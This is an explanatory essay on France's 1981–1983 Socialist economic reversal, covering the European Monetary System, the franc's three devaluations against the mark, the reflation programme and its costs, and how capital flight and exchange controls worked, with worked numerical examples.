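# France's Socialist reversal of 1981–1983 and what it shows about market pressure on elected governments

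## France's economy and currency in May 1981

On 10 May 1981 François Mitterrand, the Socialist candidate, won the French presidency with just under 52 per cent of the vote, on a programme of higher public spending, nationalisation and new jobs. His government began with *relance* (reflation), raising public spending and incomes to increase demand and employment. Money left the country, and the government devalued the franc three times between October 1981 and March 1983. By the third devaluation it had turned to austerity, which ministers called *rigueur*, and had decided to keep the franc in the European Monetary System (EMS), the 1979 arrangement under which member states held their exchange rates within agreed bands. *Analyser la politique économique à partir de facteurs sociaux* (Eloire and Dallery, 2023) describes this change of course, known in France as the *tournant de la rigueur*,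 as a reference that French debates about the left in power still cannot avoid forty years later.

### How the EMS worked

The EMS was a second attempt to link European currencies. In the mid-1970s several of them had floated together against the dollar in an arrangement known as the Snake. *Politics and Exchange Rates* (Walsh 1994) describes how West Germany set its monetary policy independently, while the other members could either hold their rate against the mark and follow German policy or let their currency float and keep their own policy. France left the Snake in 1974, rejoined, and left again in 1976.

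Floating also went badly, because a falling franc made imports more expensive, which raised French prices and pushed the franc down again. In April 1978 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to press for a new system. Schmidt wanted to protect German exporters, who lost sales whenever the dollar and the weaker European currencies fell against the mark. *The Political Economy of French Economic Policy and the Transition to EMU* (de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry, 1995) argues that France sought a stable exchange rate for its own sake as well as to curb inflation. French leaders wanted an economic record to match their international ambitions, and they had long distrusted floating rates.

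The European Council (1978), made up of the heads of government of the Community's nine members, agreed the rules of the exchange-rate mechanism in December 1978. Each currency had a central rate against the European Currency Unit (ECU), a basket of fixed amounts of the members' currencies. These rates determined a central rate for each pair of currencies, and the market rate could move up to 2.25 per cent either side of it. If the central rate were 2.40 francs to the mark, for example, the market rate could range from about 2.35 to 2.45. Countries whose currencies were floating at the time could choose a 6 per cent band, as Italy did. Britain stayed out of the mechanism.

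When a currency reached the edge of its band, the central banks had to intervene. If the mark cost 2.45 francs in this example, they had to buy francs and sell marks for as long as traders were willing to deal at that price. The Banque de France could draw the marks from its foreign-exchange reserves, its holdings of foreign currency and gold, or borrow them. The rules allowed central banks to borrow unlimited amounts from one another on very short terms. The borrower had to repay 45 days after the end of the month in which it had intervened, so a loan could last at most about eleven weeks before any extension. It could extend only a limited part of the debt, for three more months.

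The Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, could supply unlimited marks because it issued them, but the Banque de France had to repay what it borrowed in assets it could not create.

A government that no longer wanted to defend its central rate could ask for a realignment, a negotiated change that lowered some currencies' central rates and raised others. The rules required all the participating countries to agree, with the European Commission taking part. France therefore could not devalue alone and remain a member in good standing. It had to persuade the others, West Germany above all, and they could ask for something in return. The alternative was floating, which meant leaving the bands and letting the market set the franc's rate.

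The French had hoped to spread the burden more evenly. According to Walsh, the French, British and Italian governments all wanted a system more symmetrical than the Snake. By September 1978 German opposition was clear, and the French gave way. The resolution kept a little of the idea in its "divergence indicator". If a currency moved away from its ECU central rate by 75 per cent of the maximum possible spread, there was a presumption that its government would act. In principle this could apply to a strong mark as easily as to a weak franc. But a government that did nothing only had to explain itself to its partners, whereas intervention at the edge of the band was compulsory.

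### Fixed rate, free capital, own interest rate

A country can maintain any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an interest rate of its own choosing, but it cannot maintain all three for long.

Suppose French and German interest rates are both 10 per cent, money can move freely between the two countries, and everyone trusts the exchange rate. The Banque de France then cuts its rate to 7 per cent so that French firms will borrow and hire. A company treasurer with 100 million francs can leave them in Paris and have 107 million after a year, or he can change them into marks, lend the marks in Frankfurt, change the proceeds back at the same exchange rate and have 110 million. He and everyone else with francs to lend therefore buy marks.

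These sales push the franc to the floor of its band, where the Banque de France has to buy the francs on offer and pay for them in marks. Every franc it buys leaves the French banking system. French banks then run short of francs and bid for them, which pushes the interest rate back towards 10 per cent and undoes the cut.

The central bank can keep the rate at 7 per cent by lending the francs straight back to the banks, a practice called sterilisation. But the reason for selling francs remains, so the outflow continues until reserves and credit run out. The government can then put the interest rate back up, restrict the conversion of francs by law (exchange controls), or give up the exchange rate.

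The band leaves a little room. Someone who buys francs at the floor, 2.25 per cent below the central rate, gains about 2.3 per cent if the franc returns to the centre within a year, and this makes up for most of a three-point gap in interest. It works only while people expect the franc to recover. If they expect a devaluation, the sum runs the other way:

*interest rate needed on francs = interest rate on marks + expected fall of the franc over the same period*

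The extra interest investors want for holding francs depends on how soon they expect a devaluation. A treasurer who expects the franc to lose 3 per cent against the mark within three months wants francs to earn 3 per cent more than marks over that period, or roughly 12 percentage points more at an annual rate. If he expects the same loss within one month, he wants about 36 points more. Even a modest devaluation, if expected soon, can therefore require interest rates that no government would impose on its own firms for long. French firms were more exposed to high rates than most. By Walsh's figures, loans supplied 44 per cent of their finance in the first half of the 1970s, compared with 27 per cent in Britain.

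The exchange-rate rules named no leader, but in a group of countries with fixed rates between them, only one member can set its monetary policy independently, because every other member must use its own to hold its rate. *Le couple Mitterrand-Kohl* (Allemand, 2013) calls this the problem of the "nth participant". West Germany, rather than France, had this independence because it had the largest economy and a long record of low inflation, and because investors had treated the mark as a refuge since the early 1970s. If the Banque de France and the Bundesbank disagreed about interest rates, money flowed towards the mark and French reserves fell.

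In *Regional exchange rate arrangements in a world of floating rates*, Galy (1982), an economist at the Banque de France, told a meeting of central-bank economists in Basel that with stable exchange rates and perfectly mobile capital, the loss of monetary autonomy is "absolute" for every member of such an arrangement except the dominant one. He thought the arrangement could last only if capital moved without exchange controls and wages were not closely tied to prices. If wages were closely tied to prices, he argued, a tighter monetary policy would bring inflation down slowly and with heavy job losses.

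France met neither condition, since it had exchange controls and its wages largely followed its prices. In Galy's account, members whose inflation stayed high went through worsening trade, bouts of speculation, heavy use of reserves and new exchange controls, and then had to choose between repeated devaluation and deflation at home. This is close to what happened in France, but Galy was writing in December 1982, after two of the three devaluations, so he was describing events as much as forecasting them.

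Economists disagreed about how much a country lost by giving up its monetary autonomy. Keynesians thought it lost the means to lower unemployment. Galy leaned to the monetarist view that looser money brings no lasting gain in employment, and that devaluation brings no lasting gain in competitiveness because domestic prices soon catch up. On that view, France was giving up very little. The Socialists who took office in 1981 had made promises to voters that made sense only on the Keynesian view.

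### What Giscard d'Estaing and Barre left behind

The outgoing government had also tried to keep the franc stable. In 1975, after the first oil shock, French output fell by 0.3 per cent, its first fall since the war. Jacques Chirac, then prime minister, responded by raising government spending and easing monetary policy, but households saved much of the extra income and inflation did not fall. Raymond Barre, who replaced Chirac in 1976, instead gave priority to lower inflation, external balance and a steady exchange rate.

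The unions opposed Barre's plan. Employers did not support it either, because they remembered the successful devaluations of 1958 and 1969 and assumed that the exchange rate would eventually offset any excess of French inflation over that of their competitors. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry judge the experiment important for French economic thinking but unsuccessful in its results. Inflation was still 9 per cent in 1978, before the second oil shock. Unemployment rose throughout, and the share of profits in firms' output kept falling despite Barre's appeals for wage restraint.

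Jérôme Vignon, an adviser to the Socialist finance minister, described the economy of May 1981 in a note that Eloire and Dallery found in the presidential archives. Industrial production had fallen by 3.6 per cent between the first quarter of 1980 and the first quarter of 1981, unemployment had risen by 280,000, and prices were rising at 14 per cent a year. Vignon had reason to make the inheritance look bad, because he worked for the new government and wrote the note in April 1982, when its own record was under attack. But de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry, who had no such motive, give a similar account of inflation, unemployment and profits in the Barre years. Some economists judge Barre more favourably, arguing that France came through the oil shocks no worse than other developed countries.

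Weak profits had led firms to cut investment from 1975 onwards. The state made up part of the shortfall by investing in nuclear power stations and the high-speed train, but this did little for the factories that had to compete with German ones. A government that wanted to raise demand in 1981 would depend on those factories to meet it.

The franc was also overvalued, an almost automatic result of the EMS when inflation rates differ. If French prices rise five percentage points a year faster than German prices and the exchange rate does not move, French goods become about 10 per cent more expensive relative to German ones in two years. A realignment can correct the gap, but the longer a government waits, the larger the correction everyone expects.

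Interest rates already reflected this expectation. Eloire and Dallery trace a gap between French and German long-term rates that opened in 1975. French rates climbed from 1979 and peaked at the presidential election, which they read as a direct sign of what investors feared from a Socialist victory. Those fears probably explain part of the rise. But the United States was also tightening monetary policy, and its central bank had taken its main rates to 20 per cent by June 1981, so French rates would have been under upward pressure whoever won. Either way, France had less room to cut rates than the country in the worked example, because money would start to flow out if French rates were not far enough above Germany's, even if they never fell below them.

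Despite a small pre-election stimulus, France's budget deficit compared well with West Germany's, so the new government had some room to borrow and spend. The economy's weak points were inflation, trade and the currency.

Under Barre, French politicians had commonly begun to speak of the "external constraint" (*contrainte extérieure*), meaning the limits that trade deficits, foreign debt and the exchange rate place on domestic policy. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry note that the phrase's meaning was never entirely clear. Literally, it referred to the current account, the balance of a country's trade and other current payments with the rest of the world. More loosely, it meant that France had to adapt to the world outside. People readily accepted the literal sense because it was close to accounting, and a speaker could easily move from it to the looser sense, which contains a political preference.

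### The 110 Propositions

Mitterrand campaigned on the *110 Propositions pour la France*. Its economic proposals gave priority to employment, whereas Barre had given priority to reducing inflation. The fourteenth proposition was to stimulate consumer spending. Mitterrand also promised public works, social housing, 150,000 new jobs in public services such as health, education and the post, and 60,000 more with local authorities and associations. He would raise the minimum wage, cut value-added tax on essential goods to zero, introduce a tax on large fortunes, and shorten the working week to 35 hours. Men would be able to retire on a full pension at 60 and women at 55.

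The state would also take over nine industrial groups. The list came from the Common Programme, which the Socialists had signed with the Communists and the Left Radicals in 1972. The programme also provided for nationalising banking and insurance. According to the far-left group Tendance Claire (2017), the Communists had first asked to nationalise twenty-five groups, and the alliance broke up in 1977 over how far nationalisation should go.

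Much of the Socialists' stimulus was meant to last. Fonteneau and Gubian, in *Comparaison des relances françaises de 1975 et 1981-1982*, contrast it with Chirac's 1975 stimulus, which consisted of exceptional benefit payments, large public projects and temporary aid to firms. The Socialists created permanent posts, raised benefits and minimum wages, and committed to durable transfers to nationalised companies. Because a government cannot easily dismiss teachers or lower the minimum wage, a mistake in 1981 would be harder to correct than one in 1975, when one-off payments could lapse without a vote.

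The new leaders also regarded the list as a contract. The prime minister still cited the fourteenth proposition by number in April 1983, when he defended austerity before parliament. According to the official record of the Assemblée nationale (1983), he argued that the reflation had been politically indispensable to the left's legitimacy, and that he could not have asked the country for sacrifices without first keeping the promises made to it.

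The list contained very little on the currency. The twentieth proposition promised to defend the franc against speculation and to reduce foreign trade to 20 per cent of national output by 1990. It did not explain how a government could defend the franc while raising demand at home, with inflation at 14 per cent and an overvalued currency.

### A party divided over the currency

The Socialists' *Projet socialiste*, published in 1980, criticised French membership of the EMS. It said that expansion at home would run into the external constraint. It proposed to win back the domestic market through industrial policy and some protection, and to make French goods competitive again by devaluing the franc, which would take the currency out of the EMS at least temporarily. As Eloire and Dallery point out, the party's 1981 programme kept the expansion but proposed neither devaluation nor leaving the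 EMS.

They attribute the election programme's silence about the EMS to divisions within the party. Michel Rocard and his followers, the "second left", called themselves realists and wanted economic rigour. The factions led by Mitterrand and Jean-Pierre Chevènement refused to manage a liberal economy and spoke of a break with capitalism. Mitterrand had won the party's congress at Metz in April 1979 in alliance with Chevènement, against Rocard and Pierre Mauroy. A small team around Pierre Bérégovoy then drafted the programme in terms that every faction could accept, which meant leaving out the EMS. Voters who chose Mitterrand in May 1981 gave him a mandate for expansion, but they had not been asked what should happen to the franc if expansion conflicted with EMS membership.

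The men who had quarrelled at Metz now had to govern together. Mitterrand made Mauroy prime minister. Jacques Delors became minister of economy and finance, which made him responsible for defending the currency, and Laurent Fabius took charge of the budget. Bérégovoy first ran the president's staff at the Élysée, then became minister for social affairs in 1982. Rocard became minister of planning, and Chevènement became minister of research and later took on industry as well.

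Socialist leaders' factions were a poor guide to their views on the exchange rate. In the first days of the presidency, Rocard, the realist, and Chevènement, who wanted a break with capitalism, both favoured an immediate, large and unilateral devaluation. The franc had already fallen to the floor of its band on 11 May, the day after the vote and ten days before Mitterrand took office.

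## The 1981 expansion and the first two devaluations

### The decision not to devalue at once

The Banque de France had to defend the franc alone after the election, because Mitterrand had not yet taken office and the outgoing government was dealing only with routine business. By Allemand's figures, its purchases of francs cost 5 billion dollars, a third of its foreign-exchange reserves. It also raised its discount rate, at which it lent to commercial banks, to a record 18 per cent.

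Everyone agreed that France would have to devalue the franc, according to the Institut François Mitterrand's *Les années décisives* (2022), a note that grew out of a conference of former officials and historians. Mitterrand had decided before the second round of voting not to devalue straight after the election, because that would reward speculators and hurt the poorest.

Both reasons for delay had some force. An immediate devaluation would have given a quick profit to anyone who had changed francs into marks in early May, and it would have raised import prices for households with little to spare. But postponing a devaluation that everyone expects does not remove the speculators' profit. Someone who held marks from May until the franc was devalued in October still gained, less the extra interest he would have earned on francs, and the central bank had meanwhile spent reserves defending the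 old rate.

Mitterrand also had a diplomatic reason to wait, because a large unilateral devaluation would have broken the EMS rules. In a briefing note of September 1981, which Eloire and Dallery found in the presidential archives, his adviser François-Xavier Stasse called the EMS a "symbol of European cooperation". When Mitterrand first met Schmidt as president, on 24 May 1981, they spent much of the meeting discussing the franc, and the Bundesbank agreed to help support it.

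There were also good arguments for the immediate devaluation that Rocard and Chevènement wanted. The franc was already overvalued, and a new president could have blamed the devaluation on his predecessor. Exporters would have had longer to benefit. A devaluation usually worsens the trade balance before improving it, because import prices rise immediately while buyers take time to change their habits, an effect economists call the J-curve. Eloire and Dallery put the delay at 12 to 18 months, so a devaluation in May 1981 would have begun to help during 1982, when the trade deficit was widening. The economist Jean Denizet told French officials in October 1983 that he regretted France had not devalued by 15 to 20 per cent at the start.

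In *En 1981, la gauche ne pouvait pas revenir au pouvoir sans appliquer un programme ambitieux*, Muet (2022) is more doubtful about what a large devaluation could do. Muet, an economist who studied the policy at the time and later advised a Socialist prime minister, argues that the devaluations of 1958 and 1969 succeeded only because austerity accompanied them. A devaluation makes a country more competitive only if wages do not rise to match the higher price of imports. Mitterrand could have devalued in May 1981, but he had just promised to raise wages, so he probably could not have held them down enough for the devaluation to work.

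### Wages, benefits, jobs and nationalisation

The government began by raising the minimum wage by 10 per cent on 3 June 1981. Of this, 3.5 points made up for past inflation and 6.5 were a real increase. Fonteneau and Gubian report that about 1.5 million workers in industry, shops and services earned roughly the minimum that July, twice as many as a year earlier. To limit the cost to employers, the state reduced their social security contributions on low wages.

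Family allowances went up by 25 per cent in July 1981, and by another 25 per cent in February 1982 for families with two children. Housing benefit rose by 25 per cent in July and 20 per cent in December. The minimum income for old people increased from 1,416 francs a month in May 1981 to 2,300 francs in July 1983.

Counts of the new public jobs differ because they do not all include the same posts. Fonteneau and Gubian list about 110,000 state posts between July 1981 and December 1983, 35,000 jobs in hospitals and social care, and nearly 29,000 subsidised jobs in associations and local projects. These total about 174,000, close to the 170,000 that Eloire and Dallery give. Muet's figure of 143,000 seems to leave out the subsidised jobs. By his count, the government almost reached the 150,000 posts promised in public services but created only half of the 60,000 promised elsewhere.

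The working week fell from 40 hours to 39, still far from the promised 35, with no loss of pay, and employees gained a fifth week of paid holiday. Muet cites surveys of firms and finance ministry research showing that the shorter week did not reduce output. It created about 60,000 jobs, fewer than the 100,000 economists had expected, because employees produced more per hour.

Workers also gained the right to retire at 60 on a full pension after 37.5 years of contributions. Former officials told the Institut François Mitterrand conference that ministers knew the reform would become expensive from 2005, when people born after the war reached 60. Ministers were less prepared for people living longer, since even the national statistics institute believed life expectancy was levelling off.

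In early 1982 the state nationalised major banks and industrial groups, including Thomson, Saint-Gobain and Usinor. Rocard thought it unnecessary to buy all the shares. Muet agrees, and adds that the Socialists had never revised the 1972 list of firms to nationalise to take account of the oil shocks. The purchases also brought continuing costs, because many firms were short of capital. Public enterprises received 26 billion francs of new capital in 1981 and 1982, about two thirds of which went to industrial companies in competitive markets.

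New taxes paid for part of the programme. They fell mainly on high incomes, large fortunes and companies' expense accounts, and raised 6.3 billion francs in 1981 and 14.7 billion in 1982.

Fonteneau and Gubian estimate that the expansion, net of these taxes and higher employers' contributions, cost 0.25 per cent of GDP in 1981 and 1.45 per cent in 1982. The total was 1.7 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for Chirac's stimulus of 1975. Some historians give lower figures, about 1 per cent for the Socialists and about 2 per cent for Chirac, but both sets of figures show a smaller stimulus under the Socialists than under the conservative government.

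Barre had already stimulated the economy before the election. He had cut employees' health insurance contributions by one percentage point of their wages, paid farmers 4.1 billion francs, and delayed passing on the rising cost of imported energy. Muet puts these measures at half a per cent of GDP. Including them, the expansion of 1981 and 1982 was about as large as Chirac's, or as the 2.2 per cent stimulus that West Germany undertook in 1979 and 1980.

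Officials had recommended a smaller stimulus. On 21 May 1981 the head of the finance ministry's forecasting department advised Delors that a stimulus of about 0.75 per cent of national output would help growth without much harm to foreign trade. He doubted that it would reduce unemployment for long.

The Banque de France could not support the expansion with cheap credit because it had to keep interest rates high to discourage people from moving money abroad, especially between May and October 1981. In 1975, by contrast, the franc was strong and interest rates abroad were falling, so Chirac could loosen the budget and credit together.

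### Expanding while other countries contracted

The government expected growth to pay for much of its programme. According to Muet, every forecast published in 1981 predicted a world recovery in 1982, which would have raised French exports just as French demand for imports increased. The recovery did not come in time. The table gives Eloire and Dallery's figures for annual changes in volume, excluding price effects.

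| Change on previous year, per cent | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **France:** GDP | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Imports | −1.4 | 3.6 |
| Exports | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| **West Germany:** GDP | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Imports | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| Exports | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| **United States:** GDP | 2.5 | −1.8 |
| Imports | 2.6 | −1.3 |
| Exports | 1.2 | −7.7 |

French growth more than doubled in 1982, while output fell in West Germany and the United States. The stimulus was only partly responsible. Fonteneau and Gubian, working in 1985 with older statistics that put 1982 growth at 1.8 per cent, attribute 0.9 points to the Socialists' measures and 0.2 to Barre's. Firms rebuilding their stocks added 1.4 points, partly because of a large harvest, and weaker exports subtracted 0.6. These estimates depend on an economic model's assumptions, but they suggest that France would barely have grown over the two years without the two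 governments' measures.

Unemployment kept rising, though more slowly than before and more slowly than in West Germany or the United States. Muet is generous in calling it stable. He also says that employment grew by 320,000 in two years. That figure appears to come from Fonteneau and Gubian's model, which estimates that France had 225,000 more jobs in 1982, and 323,000 more in 1983, than it would have had without the Socialists' measures. Some of those were existing jobs that would otherwise have disappeared.

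Growth widened the trade deficit because imports depend mainly on spending at home, while exports depend mainly on spending abroad. Suppose a country's exports and imports are each worth a fifth of its output. If exports then fall by 1.1 per cent and imports rise by 3.6 per cent, as they did in France in 1982:

*change in trade balance = 0.20 × (−1.1 − 3.6) = −0.94 per cent of output*

A country that began with balanced trade would therefore have a deficit of nearly 1 per cent of output after a year, even if no prices had changed. If its partners had also been expanding, they would have bought more of its goods and closed some or all of the gap. Expanding alone also does less for employment at home, because part of the extra spending supports jobs in the countries that supply the imports.

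Chirac's stimulus had put a similar strain on trade. In Fonteneau and Gubian's model, it worsened the trade balance by about 0.75 per cent of GDP, slightly more than the 0.65 per cent they estimate for the Socialists' measures in 1982. But most Western governments were also stimulating their economies in 1975, and French exports rose by 10.7 per cent the following year. In 1981 and 1982, the West German and British governments were tightening their budgets. The American government loosened its budget in 1982, but high interest rates held back its economy.

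French industry was also less able than before to meet extra demand. *L'économie française en 1981 et 1982* (Charpin, Bûcher and colleagues, 1983) found that higher domestic spending worsened the external balance more directly than in the past. According to the Institut François Mitterrand, for example, French firms no longer made many of the machine tools that factories needed, so factories often had to import equipment before they could increase production.

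Vignon's figures for November 1981, which Eloire and Dallery reproduce, show consumption up by 3.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter and imports down by 0.4 per cent. French factories had spare capacity at the time. Ministers who looked at these figures had little reason to think that the expansion was increasing spending on foreign goods. The large rise in imports came only in 1982.

The rising dollar made the deficit worse because oil was priced in dollars. *Le tournant de 1983* reports that the current-account deficit tripled between 1981 and 1982, and argues that the energy bill alone cannot explain it. Eloire and Dallery think that advisers exaggerated the danger by looking at trade in current prices. The balance had deteriorated much less in volume, and some of the deterioration in value was the temporary effect of devaluation on import prices. This is a fair criticism of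 the view that France had lost its ability to compete. But importers still had to pay current prices, and the Banque de France needed dollars and marks to cover the full bill.

### October 1981

Pressure on the franc grew again in the autumn, and the Bundesbank refused to lower its interest rates. On 4 October 1981 the EMS members agreed to devalue the franc and the Italian lira by 3 per cent and to revalue the mark and the Dutch guilder by 5.5 per cent.

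Delors used the devaluation to argue for restraint, and won a freeze on 15 billion francs of public spending, about half a per cent of national output. The following month he called publicly for a pause in the reforms. On the French left, the word recalled 1937, when Léon Blum, the Socialist prime minister of the Popular Front, announced a pause in his own reforms. Mitterrand and Mauroy were furious and went ahead with the nationalisations and the second increase in family allowances early in 1982.

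The government changed the budget more quietly. Its original plans for 1982 had raised the state's civil investment by 27 per cent and its military investment by 17 per cent. It began cancelling some of this spending in February, and state investment grew little that year. The government cut investment first because it was easier to delay a building project than to take back a pension increase.

Vignon had warned in November that the October devaluation would take months to improve trade. In the meantime, bad trade figures might lead people to expect another devaluation and sell francs, which could bring one about. He advised the government to keep to its course and wait.

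By the spring of 1982, Mitterrand's advisers disagreed about how long France could wait. Stasse wrote in March that squeezing demand would increase unemployment, while prolonging the expansion would lead to a financial crisis. He preferred the tightest possible budget to protect the franc. Alain Boublil, another adviser at the Élysée, replied that Stasse was exaggerating the financial risks, and complained in April that the government was beginning to sound like Barre.

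Jacques Attali, who was close to Mitterrand, wanted to continue the expansion with a cheaper currency. On 26 May he recommended a 12 per cent realignment between the franc and the mark. He thought France should float the franc if the Germans would not agree.

### June 1982

The government stayed in the EMS and negotiated again. On 12 June 1982 its partners agreed to devalue the franc by 5.75 per cent and to revalue the mark and the guilder by 4.25 per cent. Mitterrand had prepared the public three days earlier by saying at a press conference that France could not reduce unemployment without also reducing inflation. He called this the second phase of the same policy and insisted that his objectives had not changed.

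Delors had obtained a spending freeze in October, but the June devaluation came with a full austerity plan. The government froze prices and incomes, and aimed to bring inflation down to 10 per cent in 1982 and 8 per cent in 1983. The freeze was probably meant to last four months. The Institut François Mitterrand gives that figure, as do Eloire and Dallery in describing the document issued to the press on 13 June, although they also quote an earlier history that gives six months. Once the freeze ended, negotiators could agree increases of no more than 3 per cent.

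The plan also limited the public deficit to 3 per cent of GDP. Isabelle Bouillot, a former official who spoke at the 2022 conference, said the limit was meant to reassure France's foreign partners. The austerity plan of March 1983 included the same limit.

The change in how wages followed prices had the longest-lasting effects. Until then, if prices had risen by 12 per cent over the past year, workers expected a 12 per cent raise to catch up. Firms passed on the cost, and inflation continued at much the same rate. Under the new system, wages followed the government's inflation target for the year ahead. If the target was 8 per cent, wages would rise by 8 per cent, and workers lost nothing if prices did the same. But if prices rose by 10 per cent, workers lost nearly 2 per cent of their purchasing power. The historian Michel Margairaz told the conference that linking wages to a target the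 government misses is not really indexation, and he saw the change as the start of forty years of wage austerity.

Muet defends the change. He credits it with about half of the fall in French inflation in the years that followed, and says it allowed France to avoid austerity as severe as its neighbours'. The two judgements are compatible, because the system could slow inflation by making wages rise less than prices whenever the government missed its inflation target.

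A rising dollar immediately set the plan back. According to the Institut François Mitterrand, the dollar rose by nearly 12 per cent against the franc in June 1982 alone, to around 7 francs, compared with 4 francs two years earlier. The devaluation itself caused part of the June rise. Oil and other goods priced in dollars became more expensive in France just as the government was trying to hold prices steady.

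### How far the franc fell against the mark

The announced devaluations of 3 and 5.75 per cent understate what happened between France and West Germany, because the mark went up each time the franc went down. The same was true of the third realignment, on 21 March 1983, when the franc was devalued by 2.5 per cent and the mark revalued by 5.5 per cent. The change in the mark's central rate in francs is:

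*(1 + mark's revaluation) ÷ (1 − franc's devaluation) − 1*

For October 1981 this gives 1.055 ÷ 0.97 − 1, or 8.8 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for all three realignments, using the changes Allemand reports.

| Date | Franc, per cent | Mark, per cent | Price of a mark in francs, per cent | Value of a franc in marks, per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 October 1981 | −3.00 | +5.50 | +8.8 | −8.1 |
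| 12 June 1982 | −5.75 | +4.25 | +10.6 | −9.6 |
| 21 March 1983 | −2.50 | +5.50 | +8.2 | −7.6 |
| **Cumulative** | | | **+30.2** | **−23.2** |

The last two columns show the same exchange-rate changes, one as the mark's rise against the franc and the other as the franc's fall against the mark. After March 1983, a German machine whose price in marks had not changed cost a French buyer 30 per cent more in francs than before October 1981, and a franc bought 23 per cent fewer marks. The June 1982 realignment, at 10.6 per cent, was fairly close to the 12 per cent Attali had wanted.

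Eloire and Dallery put the total devaluation at almost 11 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in 1958 and 17.5 per cent in 1969. Their total counts only the franc's own devaluations. Against the mark, which mattered most to French exporters, the franc fell more than twice as much. But that fall took seventeen months, and French inflation was five points above German inflation, so about a third of the 30 per cent change against the mark only offset two years of the inflation gap.

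Devaluing in steps also gave people three chances to profit from selling francs. A company treasurer who changed 100 million francs into marks at the central rate in September 1981, and changed them back at the new central rate after March 1983, would have had about 130 million francs, plus the interest on his marks. Francs would have earned more interest over those eighteen months, but far less than 30 per cent more.

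## How money left France and what exchange controls could stop

France had kept exchange controls since 1969, and residents could not legally hold accounts at foreign banks. But foreigners could sell francs freely, and French importers and exporters dealt in foreign currency every day. Some could bet on a devaluation by changing the date of a payment.

### The trade deficit, capital flight and speculation

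The Banque de France lost reserves partly because of the trade deficit, since importers needed more foreign currency than exporters earned. It also lost them through capital flight, which occurs when holders move money out of a country because they expect losses from devaluation, taxation or expropriation. A family that sent its savings to Geneva to escape the new wealth tax might leave them there for years. Speculators sold francs to buy them back more cheaply after a devaluation, so their money could return within weeks.

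French savers also had an older reason to move money abroad. Wyplosz (1999), in *Financial Restraints and Liberalization in Postwar Europe*, finds that France kept interest rates below inflation from 1973 to 1982 by combining exchange controls with ceilings on bank lending. Firms and the state could borrow cheaply, while savings in French banks lost value.

Balance-of-payments statistics distinguish the deficit from capital movements fairly well, but not capital flight from speculation, because they do not record motives. Illegal transfers are even harder to measure. Galy (1986), in *The role of capital controls in France's economic policy*, adds private short-term flows to "errors and omissions", the entry that makes the accounts balance, on the usual assumption that this entry reflects illegal transfers. He warns that it also contained a growing amount of unrecorded trade.

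Galy's averages for 1981 to 1984 show more capital entering France than leaving it, rather than a steady flight. They imply a current-account deficit of about 2.9 per cent of France's exports and imports combined, of which a net inflow of capital financed 1.9 points and reserves the other 1.0. The inflow includes foreign loans to the state and public companies, but private short-term money, counted with errors and omissions, also came in on average, at 1.7 per cent of trade.

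The deficit needed financing every month, but private short-term flows varied widely around their average. Their standard deviation was 4.9 per cent of trade, so a quarter one standard deviation below the average brought an outflow of about 3.2 per cent. This fits a pattern in which money left in bursts before expected devaluations and returned afterwards.

Direct investment gives a clearer view of longer-term outflows. Galy's balance, which sets French purchases of businesses abroad against foreign purchases in France, moved from a small inflow of 0.6 billion francs in 1980 to an outflow of 11.9 billion in 1981 and 9.8 billion in 1982, then shrank to 1.6 billion in 1983. The jump in 1981 suggests that some owners were moving wealth out of reach of the new government, but companies also invest abroad for ordinary commercial reasons. Even if the entire outflow of 1981 and 1982 was capital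 flight, it was worth less than 4 billion dollars, compared with the 5 billion the Banque de France had spent supporting the franc after the May 1981 vote.

### Early payments and late receipts

A French exporter who expected a devaluation could keep his marks or dollars abroad and convert them later for more francs. An importer could pay his foreign supplier early, before the bill rose in francs. Economists call these practices leads and lags. French firms had used them before. Mathis (1981), in *L'évolution des mouvements de capitaux à court terme*, identified importers and exporters as the key to the country's short-term capital flows between 1967 and 1978.

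Small delays can move large sums because trade is so large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that French exporters earn 2 billion dollars a week and importers spend 2 billion. The exporters sell their dollars, the importers buy them, and reserves do not change. Then every exporter decides to wait two weeks longer before converting his receipts. For two weeks the importers can get dollars only from the Banque de France:

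*2 weeks × 2 billion dollars a week = 4 billion dollars of reserves*

In the third week, exporters begin to convert the receipts they held back in the first, so reserves stop falling. But the 4 billion dollars stay abroad until exporters shorten the delay. If importers also start paying two weeks early, they need another 4 billion. Reserves have then fallen by 8 billion dollars, even though trade is balanced and nobody has moved any savings.

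An importer can have the same effect on reserves without paying early. If he owes marks in three months, he can buy them forward, agreeing the price with his bank now and taking delivery later. This is called forward cover. The bank would lose money if the mark rose in the meantime, so it normally buys the marks at once. The Banque de France then has to supply the marks three months before the importer's bill is due.

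In 1986 a new government relaxed the rules and let importers cover their currency risk six months ahead. Galy estimated that if the franc came under pressure again, importers might bring forward payments for about six weeks of imports. He expected this to do serious damage to the reserves, although France had just rebuilt them.

### Selling francs from abroad

Foreigners could convert francs whenever they liked, but they first had to own some or borrow them. The eurofranc market, in which francs were deposited and lent outside France, was small. According to the *Fifty-Third Annual Report* (1983) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), banks outside France owed foreign depositors 11.3 billion dollars' worth of francs at the end of 1982, and ten times as much in marks. Speculators could not have sold all 11.3 billion, because BIS figures also count deposits that banks make with one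 another.

A speculator without francs could sell them forward. He agreed to deliver francs to a bank a month later in return for marks, at a price fixed in advance, and hoped to buy the francs more cheaply before then. The bank did not want to hold a currency that was about to fall, so it sold the francs forward to another bank. The last bank in the chain protected itself by borrowing francs and selling them for marks immediately.

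Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz (1996), in *Is There a Safe Passage to EMU?*, argue that nearly all currency speculation, including speculation with options, amounts to borrowing a currency and selling it for another. Speculators against the franc must borrow francs either from banks in France or from the stock already abroad. The stock abroad is limited, but French banks can keep lending as long as the Banque de France sterilises its purchases of francs.

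The most important of the French controls was a ban on lending francs to non-residents. By the currency crisis of 1992, French banks could again lend francs abroad. Eichengreen and colleagues find that the banks' net lending to foreigners rose by 28.7 billion dollars between May and August of that year, while the Banque de France lost 37.9 billion dollars of reserves. Ten years earlier, under the ban, speculators had to find most of their francs in a market of about 11 billion dollars.

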